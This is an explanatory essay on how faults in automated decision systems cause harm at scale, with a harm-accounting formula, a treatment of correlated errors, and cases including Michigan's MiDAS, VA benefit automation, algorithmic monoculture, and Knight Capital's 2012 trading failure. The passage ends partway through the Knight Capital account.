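# Scale, Speed and Late Correction of Harm in Automated High-Stakes Decisions

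## What automated high-stakes decisions are and how their harm adds up

Governments, banks, employers and hospitals decide who gets a benefit, a loan, an interview or a course of treatment. Software now does part of this work, a practice called automated decision-making. Some programs apply rules that officials wrote in advance, some compare records across databases, and some use statistical models trained on past cases. Institutions adopt automated decision-making because it is fast and treats similar cases the same way. But a single defect in a rule, a model or a data source (a *shared fault*) produces the same error in every case it affects, and the errors can pile up for a long time before anyone recognises that the system is causing them. The damage depends on how many people the fault affects, how long it lasts and how much of the loss can later be repaired.

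An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes, or that takes effect unless a human intervenes. A *high-stakes decision* is one that can seriously affect someone's income, health, home, liberty, work or education. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports no consensus on what algorithmic decision-making means, and laws differ on which decisions count.

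### Four everyday examples

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a social security system that evaluates whether someone is entitled to a payment and how large it should be. Another of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In hiring, software rejects every applicant who lacks the minimum qualifications an employer has set. In medicine, points formulas rank people for scarce care. Stanford's hospital system used one to allocate COVID-19 vaccines among its staff, and it put only five of the hospital's 1,300 residents in the first group, according to *Why AI is just automation*, Joshua Kroll's essay for the US think tank Brookings.

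The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* provides a test for high-stakes decisions. It treats a decision as significant if it has a legal effect on a person or a "similarly significant" effect. A refused visa, a tax bill and a fine all have legal effects. To judge whether other effects are similarly significant, the data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to consider the person's finances, job prospects, health, education and housing, among other things. A frozen bank account can qualify, but a film recommendation usually does not. The ICO also warns organisations that make decisions in volume that the same decision may be trivial for one person and grave for another, so they should protect everyone if they cannot reliably tell these cases apart.

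### Software that decides, software that waits for an objection, software that advises

In the simplest arrangement, software makes the decision and no person reviews it. For example, an airport e-gate checks a passport and opens. A factory system predicts each worker's productivity and sets the pay for the next shift. Regulators have acted against such systems. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) describes a Dutch penalty, now under appeal, for automatically suspending and deactivating drivers' accounts.

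Other software makes decisions that stand unless a human objects, such as an officer who may see the outcome and stop it. Sometimes the objection has to come from the person affected. The ICO describes a bank whose system sets credit limits in real time, with no human looking at a case until the customer challenges it. Once a decision has taken effect, an objection can only repair the harm, not prevent it. The ICO counts human involvement as meaningful only if it comes before the organisation applies the decision.

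Advisory software leaves the decision to a person. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024) gives the example of a program that flags a traveller as suspicious, after which an immigration officer decides whether to let the traveller through. A clocking-in system reports repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

These distinctions blur in practice, because a person who nominally decides may simply approve whatever the system proposes, for lack of time, context or skill, or because following the computer feels safer than overruling it. The ICO therefore says that reviewers need the authority to change the outcome, the training to understand the system's limits and a grasp of the relevant facts, and that they must apply these to every decision, not just in occasional spot checks. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026)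 refers to evidence that this is implemented inconsistently.

Rules differ on whether they cover systems that only advise a human decision-maker. The UK safeguards, which Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* dates to 5 February 2026, apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Canada's federal rules are broader. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they cover even systems that only produce a score or a summary for the officer who decides. Australia's disclosure rules, which start on 10 December 2026, also cover programs that "make or inform" a decision, according to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026). The broader definition is better for estimating harm, because if officers accept every recommendation, wrong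 advice harms as many people as wrong automated decisions would.

### Fixed rules, data matching and machine learning

Automated decisions need not involve artificial intelligence. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes three kinds of automation. Programmers can translate existing written rules into code, as agencies do for benefits eligibility. They can use machine learning to copy informal judgements that people made in the past, as in essay grading. Or they can have a computer search past data for patterns that predict an outcome, such as loan repayment, and base decisions on those predictions. Data matching spans these categories. A program links records about one person from several sources, then either applies a rule to the result or passes it to an official to act on.

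Each technique has its own ways of failing. A programmer can mistranslate a policy, or quietly settle a question that the policy left open. A matching program can attach one person's earnings to another person's file. A model trained on a bank's previous customers can underrate people who do not resemble them. A form can also cause errors. In an example from the textbook chapter, an assessor had to record whether a patient had any foot problems and entered that there were none, because the patient was an amputee. In all these techniques, the output follows mechanically from the input. As the Brookings essay argues, a rule that a computer discovered in data is still a rule. A machine applying it has little capacity to detect that it is wrong.

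Some official definitions of automated decisions exclude the simplest systems. The ICO does not count merely applying a rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's choice of which payment cards to accept. Canada exempts software that implements straightforward legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. These exclusions suit an account of harm less well than they suit laws about delegating judgement to machines, because software can cause harm without exercising judgement. If a programmer types 19 instead of 18, the software turns away every eligible 18-year-old who applies.

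Automation has real advantages over what it replaces. Human decision-makers are inconsistent, and a banker's discretion tends to favour well-connected customers. Software applies one standard to everyone, and it can keep a complete record of inputs, rule and result that can be inspected later. The ICO found that automated recruitment had significant benefits for employers, according to Dechert's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. Ezzell (2025), in *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI*, cautions that the harms in her catalogue may or may not be worse than those of human decisions. An error rate is therefore of little use on its own and has to be combined with the other quantities that determine how much harm a fault does.

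### An accounting formula

A rough total for the harm from one fault is:

**H = v × e × (1 − c) × (D + S) × h × (1 − q)**

- v is the number of decisions the system makes each day.
- e is the share of those decisions that are wrong and go against the person.
- c is the share of those wrong decisions that someone catches before they take effect.
- D is the *detection lag*, in days: the time from the first wrong decision to the recognition that the system is at fault.
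- S is the *stopping lag*, in days: the time from that recognition until the faulty decisions cease.
- h is the average harm to each person affected, in money or some other unit.
- q is the share of that harm that somebody later repairs.

The terms up to and including (D + S) give a number of people, as long as each decision concerns a different person. The last two terms convert that number into the harm that remains after any repair.

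Engineers who keep online services running use a similar formula. *Know thy enemy* describes how Brown's team at Google ranks risks to a service. They add the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiply the sum by the number of failures expected in a year and the proportion of users affected. The formula for H covers a single fault rather than a year's worth, so it has no term for frequency. It needs h and q because, unlike most outages, the effects of a wrong decision, such as the loss of a flat, continue after engineers fix the system.

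Those two terms have a counterpart in human rights practice. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012) judges the severity of an impact by its gravity, the number of people affected and any limits on restoring them to their earlier position. By that standard, compensation raises q only so far as it achieves that restoration.

### A worked example

A hypothetical benefits system makes 5,000 decisions a day and wrongly refuses or cuts a payment in 2 per cent of them, or 100 a day. Nobody catches these errors before they take effect. The agency takes 60 days to recognise the fault and another 10 to stop it, so over those 70 days the system harms 7,000 people. An office that makes 50 decisions a day, with the same error rate and delays, would harm one person a day, or 70 in total.

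| Change to the example | Wrong decisions a day | Days the fault runs | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 7,000 |
| Error rate halved to 1% | 50 | 70 | 3,500 |
| Total lag halved | 100 | 35 | 3,500 |
| Detection lag alone halved | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Stopping lag alone halved | 100 | 65 | 6,500 |
| Error rate and total lag both halved | 50 | 35 | 1,750 |

In this example, halving the error rate would save 3,500 people from harm, and so would halving the total lag or catching half the wrong decisions before they take effect. Agencies and vendors who work only on accuracy are therefore using just one of several ways to reduce harm. Efforts to shorten the lag should focus on its longest part, which here is detection. Faster detection would save 3,000 people, while a faster stop would save 500.

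Money can stand in for h. If each of the 7,000 loses £1,000 and the agency later repays 60% of the losses, £2.8 million of harm remains.

The error rate also depends on which decisions are counted. If this system decides against one applicant in ten, it makes 500 adverse decisions a day, and the 100 wrong ones are a fifth of those, though only two per cent of all decisions.

The central system harms 7,000 people and the small office 70, but a hundred such offices, each making 50 decisions a day with the same error rate and lags, would also harm 7,000 between them. High volume therefore creates no extra harm if small offices would have got the same decisions wrong. The central system is worse only if its errors are more frequent, escape more checks, last longer or do more lasting damage. One reason to expect a difference is that its errors share a cause, while those of a hundred offices mostly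 would not.

### Where the formula breaks down

Brown warns against mistaking concrete numbers for precise ones and suggests aiming for the right order of magnitude. This is also good advice for estimating H, because its terms vary and depend on one another.

The number of decisions rises as an agency extends a system to new regions, and the error rate shifts when the applicants change. The share of errors caught depends on the number of decisions, because a fixed number of reviewers has less time for each case as cases increase. An average error rate also hides how errors cluster. Even if the overall rate is 2%, nearly everyone in one small group could get the wrong decision.

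Lowering the error rate can lengthen the detection lag, because rarer errors are harder to notice. If the agency in the example recognises the fault only after 6,000 wrong decisions, detection takes the original 60 days at 100 wrong decisions a day, but 120 days at half that rate. With 10 more days to stop the system, the fault at the lower rate harms 6,500 people, not the 3,500 in the table. The delay can therefore cancel most of the gain from better accuracy. The example also gives the large system and the small office equal lags for simplicity. In practice the lags may differ, because a large system generates evidence faster, while a small office may have a clerk who knows the applicants and spots the first mistake.

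The harm per person can grow while the error persists. A missed payment leads to rent arrears, which can lead to eviction. Suppose each person in the example loses £10 for every day from the wrong decision until the fault stops, when the agency corrects every case at once. The wait ranges from 70 days for the first people affected to almost none for the last, averaging 35 days, so the total loss is about £2.45 million. Halving the error rate would reduce that to roughly £1.2 million, while halving the lag would reduce it to about £610,000, because fewer people would be affected and each would be affected for less time. When harm accumulates in this way, faster correction prevents more of it than the basic formula implies.

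Multiplication also treats unlike harms as interchangeable. H is the same whether 7,000 people lose £10 each or 70 people lose £1,000 each, though few would regard those outcomes as equally bad. The UN guide avoids this problem by weighing the gravity of the harm and the number of people affected separately.

Finally, the longer detection takes, the smaller the share of harm that can usually be repaired, because people move away, records disappear and some losses become permanent. Suppose an agency can repair 80% of the harm if it finds the fault in 10 days but only 50% if it takes 60. If stopping the system takes another 10 days in either case, early detection leaves 2,000 people with 20% of their losses unrepaired, and late detection leaves 7,000 people with 50% unrepaired. Late detection lets the fault run three and a half times as long and leaves almost nine times as much harm unrepaired.

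## Why one fault can reach many people

If software takes over decisions from staff and gets fewer of them wrong, it harms fewer people. For example, if clerks wrongly refuse 5% of 1,000 applicants and a program wrongly refuses 2%, the program harms 20 people instead of 50. The program is then better, unless its victims suffer for longer or lose more. Speed alone does not make software harm more people than the clerks did. When software does harm more people, it is usually because it makes many more decisions than the staff could, or because its errors come from a single defect and so occur together.

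### More accurate software that makes more decisions

Staff time limits how many files an agency can open. Suppose a fraud unit investigates 1,000 people a year and wrongly accuses 10% of them, or 100 people. Software that replaces the unit wrongly accuses only 2% of the people it checks, but each check costs almost nothing, so the agency runs 10,000 a year and wrongly accuses 200 people, twice as many as before.

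The accusations also become less reliable as the search widens. Investigators mostly open files because something looked suspicious, and fraud is fairly common in such files. If 200 of 1,000 suspects committed fraud, a test that catches 90% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of honest people produces 180 correct accusations and 8 false ones. If the agency then runs the same test on 100,000 claimants, of whom 500 committed fraud, it gets 450 correct accusations and 995 false ones, so more than two-thirds of the accusations are wrong.

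An agency can widen a search most easily by including old cases, because the records already exist. It can run a new rule over years of closed files in a night. The people in those files are also the least able to answer, because they may have moved house or thrown away their payslips.

A wider search is not necessarily a mistake. In the example it finds 270 more frauds, and where software grants benefits, more decisions mean a shorter queue. But an agency that reports only the accuracy of its new system leaves out the number of decisions, which may have grown more than any other figure.

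### What correlation does to the number of errors

Simple algebra can show the effect of a shared fault. Suppose there are N decisions, each with probability e of being wrong. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if decision i is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the number of errors, K, is the sum of all the Xᵢ. The expected value of K is Ne, whether or not the errors are independent.

The spread around that average does depend on how they relate. Each Xᵢ has variance e(1 − e). Each pair of decisions has a covariance of ρe(1 − e), where ρ is the correlation between their errors: 0 if one error gives no information about another, and 1 if the decisions are always right or wrong together. There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so:

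**Var(K) = Ne(1 − e) + N(N − 1)ρe(1 − e) = Ne(1 − e)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

With 10,000 decisions and an error probability of 1%, the formula gives these values:

| Correlation ρ | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 100 |
| 1 | 100 | about 995 |

If errors are uncorrelated, almost every batch of 10,000 decisions contains between 80 and 120 errors. If they are perfectly correlated, a batch has a 99% chance of containing no errors and a 1% chance of being entirely wrong. Even a correlation of 0.01 roughly describes a system in which half the batches have no errors and the other half have errors in 2% of their decisions.

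Correlation therefore makes bad outcomes larger without raising the average number of people harmed, so the doubt at the start of this section is partly right. An appeals office that can handle 150 wrong decisions would almost never exceed its capacity if errors were independent, but if they were perfectly correlated, it would receive either no cases or 10,000 at once. Making more decisions does not remove this problem. At a million decisions, the expected number of errors is 10,000. The standard deviation would be about 100 if errors were independent, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 9,950, nearly as large as the average.

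Human decisions are correlated too, since clerks share manuals, managers and training courses. Automated decisions are more correlated, and how much more depends on how much the result of a human decision varies with each clerk's own judgement.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan met both conditions. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. The state was short of money after the recession. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state's auditor thought the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

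MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a suit by people whom the agency had accused, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", chains of fixed rules that the agency had written. When the records disagreed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had opted for electronic messages and 14 if they used paper. If no answer came, the system recorded a finding that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice responses led to the same finding, even when the claimant had indicated that the mistake was not intentional.

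The software thus treated a mismatch as showing both that the claimant had received too much money and that the claimant had meant to cheat. The overpayment was often real, but according to the court, nothing in the program could establish intent. An advocate for claimants told Michigan Public (2015) that whenever a claimant's answers differed from the employer's, the system assumed possible fraud only by the claimant.

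Some of the mismatches were not real. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised the agency, recommended spreading the quarterly figure evenly across the weeks when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. A worker might earn $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and truthfully report no earnings for the other seven. Averaging would show earnings of $600 in every week of the quarter, making those seven reports look false. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging.

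The consultants also proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it, but the agency did not adopt this safeguard. They wanted the questionnaire to explain the accusation and make clear that claimants had to answer. The agency's new form did neither. But the consultants also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud, and to offer claimants fewer answers that pointed to an innocent mistake.

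In a fully automatic case, no employee looked at the file at any point between the first flag and the seizure of a tax refund. Staff could take over most of the steps, but they applied the same logic trees. One plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, had three fraud findings against her. An employee had opened the cases, and an agency witness attributed the findings to an examiner. But in the system's log, each change of status was labeled as automatic processing, and the changes were seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

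#### Old claims and large penalties

The agency's search also covered past claimants. Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that MiDAS issued findings on claims going back to 2007, and that the agency sent many of the findings to addresses years out of date. Mendyk had last received benefits in March 2012. The agency mailed its 2013 questionnaire and its fraud notices to a house where she no longer lived.

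The look-back made the rule about unanswered questionnaires much more dangerous. Someone who stopped claiming years ago has no reason to check the agency's website, so their silence may mean less than that of someone still drawing benefits. Another plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, had signed up for electronic messages but admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and ignoring letters on her account because she no longer wanted benefits. In May 2015, almost two years after her last payment, MiDAS generated a fraud finding against her for not replying.

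A fraud finding cost claimants far more than the overpayment. The law added a penalty of twice the disputed sum if it was under $500, and four times the sum otherwise. The agency billed Cahoo for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. It billed Mendyk $32,748, including interest, and took $5,983.71 from her wages and tax refunds between 2014 and 2016. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and many learned of the finding only after the deadline. According to Kohl, the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million within about a year of the system's launch.

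Mendyk's case also shows that a reversal rate cannot establish whether a particular fraud finding was right. She accepted that she had reported her wages incorrectly but said it was a mistake. In 2017, during bankruptcy proceedings, she signed a judgment in which she admitted the fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70.

#### What the 93% figure measures

The 93% error rate often cited for MiDAS comes from a subset of its cases. According to the Associated Press (2017), the state had about 53,600 cases and had by then reviewed 22,427 that the computer had decided alone. It overturned 20,965 of those and upheld 1,462. Kohl, however, applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 fraud findings.

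The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published the final count seven months later in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The count covers every fraud penalty from October 2013 to August 2015 that the claimant had not appealed.

| Cases the state reviewed | Number | Share of fraud findings it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
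| All cases decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases the computer started and an investigator then handled | 22,589 | 44% |
| All computer and investigator cases together | 62,784 | about 70% (calculated) |

Those percentages imply about 44,000 reversals, or roughly 65 wrong fraud findings for each day the system ran. If the first batch falls entirely within the 40,195, the state reversed about 74% of the remainder, so the early figure overstated the overall rate. The categories may have changed over time. In the spring, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) had reported about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, not 22,589.

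These figures are shares of accusations, not of all the claims that MiDAS checked, and they do not show how many people owed nothing. The agency explained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, it said, it had drawn the wrong conclusion from quarterly wages. The most common fault was therefore inferring intent from overpayment. The program made that inference in the same way every time, so it is unsurprising that so many findings were reversed together.

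The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but it is weak evidence of how much, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and stronger cases may have been more likely to reach them. Even with an investigator involved, more than four in ten findings were not upheld. Staff who follow the same logic trees as the computer will tend to repeat its mistakes.

#### The settlements

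The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Hector's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* reports that the state agreed in a February 2017 federal settlement to stop collecting from people the system had accused and to give future claimants notice and time to respond. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement as putting into writing reforms the agency had already made. By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The legislature later banned fraud findings based only on a discrepancy found by a computer and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%.

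Compensation for the wider damage took longer. Claimants had filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015. The state supreme court ruled in 2019 that the class could include only people from whom the agency had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. The Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) put the settlement at $20 million. The state had reversed around 44,000 findings, but Carr reports that the settlement a court approved in January 2024 covered about 3,000 people. That averages about $6,700 each before any legal fees.

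The *Cahoo* suit achieved less against the officials in charge. The fault had affected tens of thousands of people in the same way, but the trial judge refused to let the suit proceed as a class action, which left four individual claims. The appeals court ruled that two agency supervisors were immune (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The judges reasoned that these four claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the agency took anything, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful.

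### A repeated defect in veterans' benefits

MiDAS accused people, but software that can only approve claims can also repeat one defect thousands of times. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. In May 2020, the VA began phasing in a program that reads scanned forms and death certificates, applies fixed rules and grants the benefit without human involvement. If the rules do not support a grant, the claim goes to staff, so the program never refuses anyone.

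The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined such grants made from September 2023 to August 2024. It sampled 160 of about 8,100 decisions and found two very different kinds of problem.

The first concerned the paperwork. None of the 160 decisions set out the evidence as the rules required, and most listed only the death certificate. In 145 cases the letter left out the "favourable findings", facts such as a valid marriage that the department must accept in any later claim. Scaling up from these cases gives at least 8,000 defective decisions or letters, though the evidence supported the grant in most of them. These defects matter to a family that later has to rely on the record, but they did not in themselves change what anyone received.

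The second kind of error affected payments and was far rarer than the faults in the letters, which affected nearly all decisions. Nine of the 160 cases led to a wrong payment. Some families received a benefit without proof that military service had contributed to the death. Others received too little because the system had set the wrong start date or missed an allowance for a spouse who needed a carer. The inspector general's headline figure is a cautious one, that at least 2% of decisions led to wrong payments, worth at least $2.7 million. The central estimate is 418 cases, or about 5%, worth $6.7 million, but its margin of error is wide because the sample contained so few wrong payments.

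In April 2020, just before the rollout, a department analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate, which was the main paperwork defect. Managers closed the report that month without making a change because they thought the decision and the letter together listed enough. The inspector general found similar errors in 20 more decisions from the autumn of 2025.

Quality checks did not revisit the question because the checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had followed its rules and reached the right result, not whether the letter met the law. The benefits administration defended having a different checklist, arguing that the one for staff tests for "human variance that does not exist" in an automated system. That is true, but checking that the software followed its rules does not show whether the rules are right. Because the same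 rules apply to every case, the checklist also needed to test the rules themselves.

The administration accepts most of the recommendations but maintains that the automated decisions comply with the law. It has promised to change the letters and records by 31 October 2026.

### When many institutions use the same model

In Michigan and at the VA, one institution repeated a fault across many people. If several institutions rely on the same model, a fault in it can also affect the same person at each of them.

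Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2⁵, so about three people get no offers. If all five use one model that gives the same answer each time, they all reject the same 2,000 people. The total number of wrong rejections is 10,000 in both cases, but the harm is probably not equal, since someone with four other offers loses little from one wrong rejection. A count of wrong decisions, and the accounting formula for H that builds on it, would not capture this difference.

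Computer scientists call this reliance on a common system *algorithmic monoculture*. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that it can do harm even when the shared algorithm works as intended and is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms hire in turn from the same candidates, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluator. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on the same list, with the same mistakes. A separate evaluator would make more mistakes, but different ones, and might notice a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low.

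Each firm does better by replacing its evaluators with a more accurate algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use the same algorithm, their hires can be worse overall than if both had kept their evaluators. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it is still better. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from measurements of real markets.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance if the systems failed independently. It calls any excess over chance *outcome homogenisation*. On standard datasets for testing fairness, models that shared training data reliably showed more of it. The results were less clear for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended heavily on the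 method of adaptation. Systems from different suppliers can therefore still fail the same people if they were trained on the same data, while sharing a supplier does not guarantee identical failures.

Language models raise the second possibility in particular. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that, after allowing for accuracy, models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

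Some of that agreement may come from the questions, since any model could choose a wrong answer that looks plausible. Test questions are also very different from job applications. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a market with many vendors avoids monoculture by providing many independent judgements. They also raise a concern about using one model to check another, because a checker with the same weaknesses will miss the errors that matter most.

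### The case that software is easier to correct

A consistent fault is easier to find and correct. If a defect affects every decision, checking one file is enough to find it. If it affects 2% of decisions, a random sample of 160 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. Once an engineer corrects the rule, every later decision benefits, whereas a hundred clerks with different bad habits must each be corrected separately, and some will return to their old habits.

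Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) develop this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. A manager who turns down an applicant may conceal the real reason or not know it, but an investigator can rerun an algorithm with one detail changed and see whether the answer changes. They say this works only if the institution keeps the necessary data and records of its design choices, and outsiders can access them.

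In a 2019 newspaper essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan compared two of his own studies. He and a colleague had spent months sending out invented CVs to detect racial bias among employers, and they did not learn from the result how to change the employers' minds. In the other study, his team needed only the records to detect bias in a healthcare algorithm, and they could then build a less biased version.

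In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai (2022) argue that human decision-making is itself a kind of procedure with well-known defects. People tire, rely on misleading shortcuts and follow the group. Coglianese and Lai therefore argue that an agency deciding whether to automate should compare the digital process with the human one it would replace, faults included.

The cases above partly support this argument. The agency stopped MiDAS from making automatic fraud decisions by switching off one function, which was faster than any retraining programme could have been. The VA's paperwork defect was present in every sampled file, so it was easy to find. But that helps only if somebody asks the right question and has the authority to act. The VA had a written report of its defect before launch and did not fix it. Correcting a rule also does nothing for the people it has already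 harmed, and Michigan needed two more years to review its old findings.

#### Staff errors at the same department

Evidence from the VA itself supports the other half of the argument, that people also make many mistakes. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (August 2026) examined cases where staff had proposed to reduce or end a veteran's disability payments. It estimated that staff had made at least one error in about 9,300 of 27,100 cases, or 34%. About 4,000 of those led to wrong payments, worth at least $16.9 million.

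The software looks better if that 34% is compared with the 2% for automated awards, but worse if it is compared with the "nearly all" figure for defective letters, so neither comparison is enough to judge automation overall.

| | Automated survivor grants | Disability reductions by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the period | about 8,100 | about 27,100 |
| Any legal or procedural error | at least 8,000 | about 9,300 (34%) |
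| Wrong payment | at least 2%; central estimate about 5% | about 4,000 (15%) |
| What the decision does | grants a benefit | reduces or ends a benefit |
| Which cases it covers | those that satisfy fixed rules | those where staff proposed a cut |

Neither comparison works, because the tasks differ. The software handles claims that fit its rules and passes the rest to staff, so its cases are easier. Reducing a disability payment can mean reassessing a medical condition or undoing an earlier mistake, and it involves a proposal, a waiting period and a final decision, each of which can go wrong. The errors also differ, since the 34% includes letters that gave the wrong reason for a cut, incomplete records, wrong dates, and reductions that staff proposed but never completed. A fair test would give the same claims to the software and to staff and judge the results by the same standard.

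People working under one set of procedures can also share a fault, and many of the staff errors had a common origin. The department's letter-writing systems had no standard text for correcting the department's own earlier mistakes, so staff at the three offices inspectors visited used various local templates. Final decisions in such cases need approval from a manager or reviewer only if new evidence has arrived since the proposal. In about 4,400 of the 5,900 faulty decisions of this kind, new evidence had arrived but staff had not obtained approval.

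In a letter to one veteran, the department attributed a proposed cut to an improvement in a heart condition, when the real reason was the department's own earlier error. The notice was invalid, so the cut was premature, and it cost the veteran about $26,600 over 2024 and 2025. The inspector general recommended mandatory standard letters, and the department agreed. Standard wording should prevent such mistakes, but if the new text contains an error, every veteran in the same position will receive it.

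## Why speed leaves less time for checking

A clerk who copies a faulty letter makes one mistake at a time, so a colleague may question it after a few copies. Software can send thousands of copies before anyone reads one. Fast computation matters less when the result takes effect slowly. If a program reaches its answer in a second but the answer takes effect a month later, there is still time to check it.

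### Deciding, taking effect and deciding again

Mistakes can be caught or corrected in three periods. The decision-maker can notice a mistake while the decision is being made. The affected person can object before the decision takes effect, as long as someone tells them about it. Between one decision and the next, everyone has a chance to correct the records before the system uses them again. Automation usually shortens the first period, but institutions choose whether to shorten the other two.

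*Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) divides the speed of algorithms into four dimensions: duration, timing, frequency and lived time. Duration is how long a judgement takes. Some conduct can be understood only after a while, so a quick judgement can come before the evidence is available. Susser imagines a message that reads like a death threat until later posts show that the recipient had lured the sender to a surprise party.

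Timing is whether a system acts before or after the conduct it judges. A bank's fraud software can block a payment before it goes through, so the customer may learn of the suspicion only when the payment fails. Some American lenders can disable a car remotely as soon as a borrower misses a payment. Susser points out that they mainly do this to people with poor credit, while other borrowers get time to pay.

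Making a judgement more often can change its purpose. Checking an ankle monitor more often simply shows sooner that someone has left home. But a credit score is supposed to describe a person's conduct over a long period. If every event changes the score immediately, it becomes a reaction to single events, and people have "less time to notice they are moving in the wrong direction" and put it right. Frequency also affects lived time, which is how the process feels to the person being judged. Susser speculates that people will see decisions as beyond challenge if they come too fast and too often.

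Frequent checks also multiply false alarms. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest claimant. If the errors are independent, the claimant's chance of at least one false flag in a year is 1% with an annual check, 11% with monthly checks and 97% with daily checks. But if a wrong record causes the errors, every check flags the same claimant until someone corrects the record.

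Susser focuses on the person being judged, but speed also leaves institutions less time for checking. An agency that runs a new rule once a month has weeks to study the first batch before the second, but only a day if it runs the rule every night.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading is an extreme case. Knight Capital Americas, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order, a software failure on 1 August 2012 lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

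The defect was seven years old. Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter to detect when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

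In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was supposed to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Installation began on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

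At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm had almost an hour and a half to find the missed server before the losses began.

When the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that they were complete but did not send this information to the router. Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen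 did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

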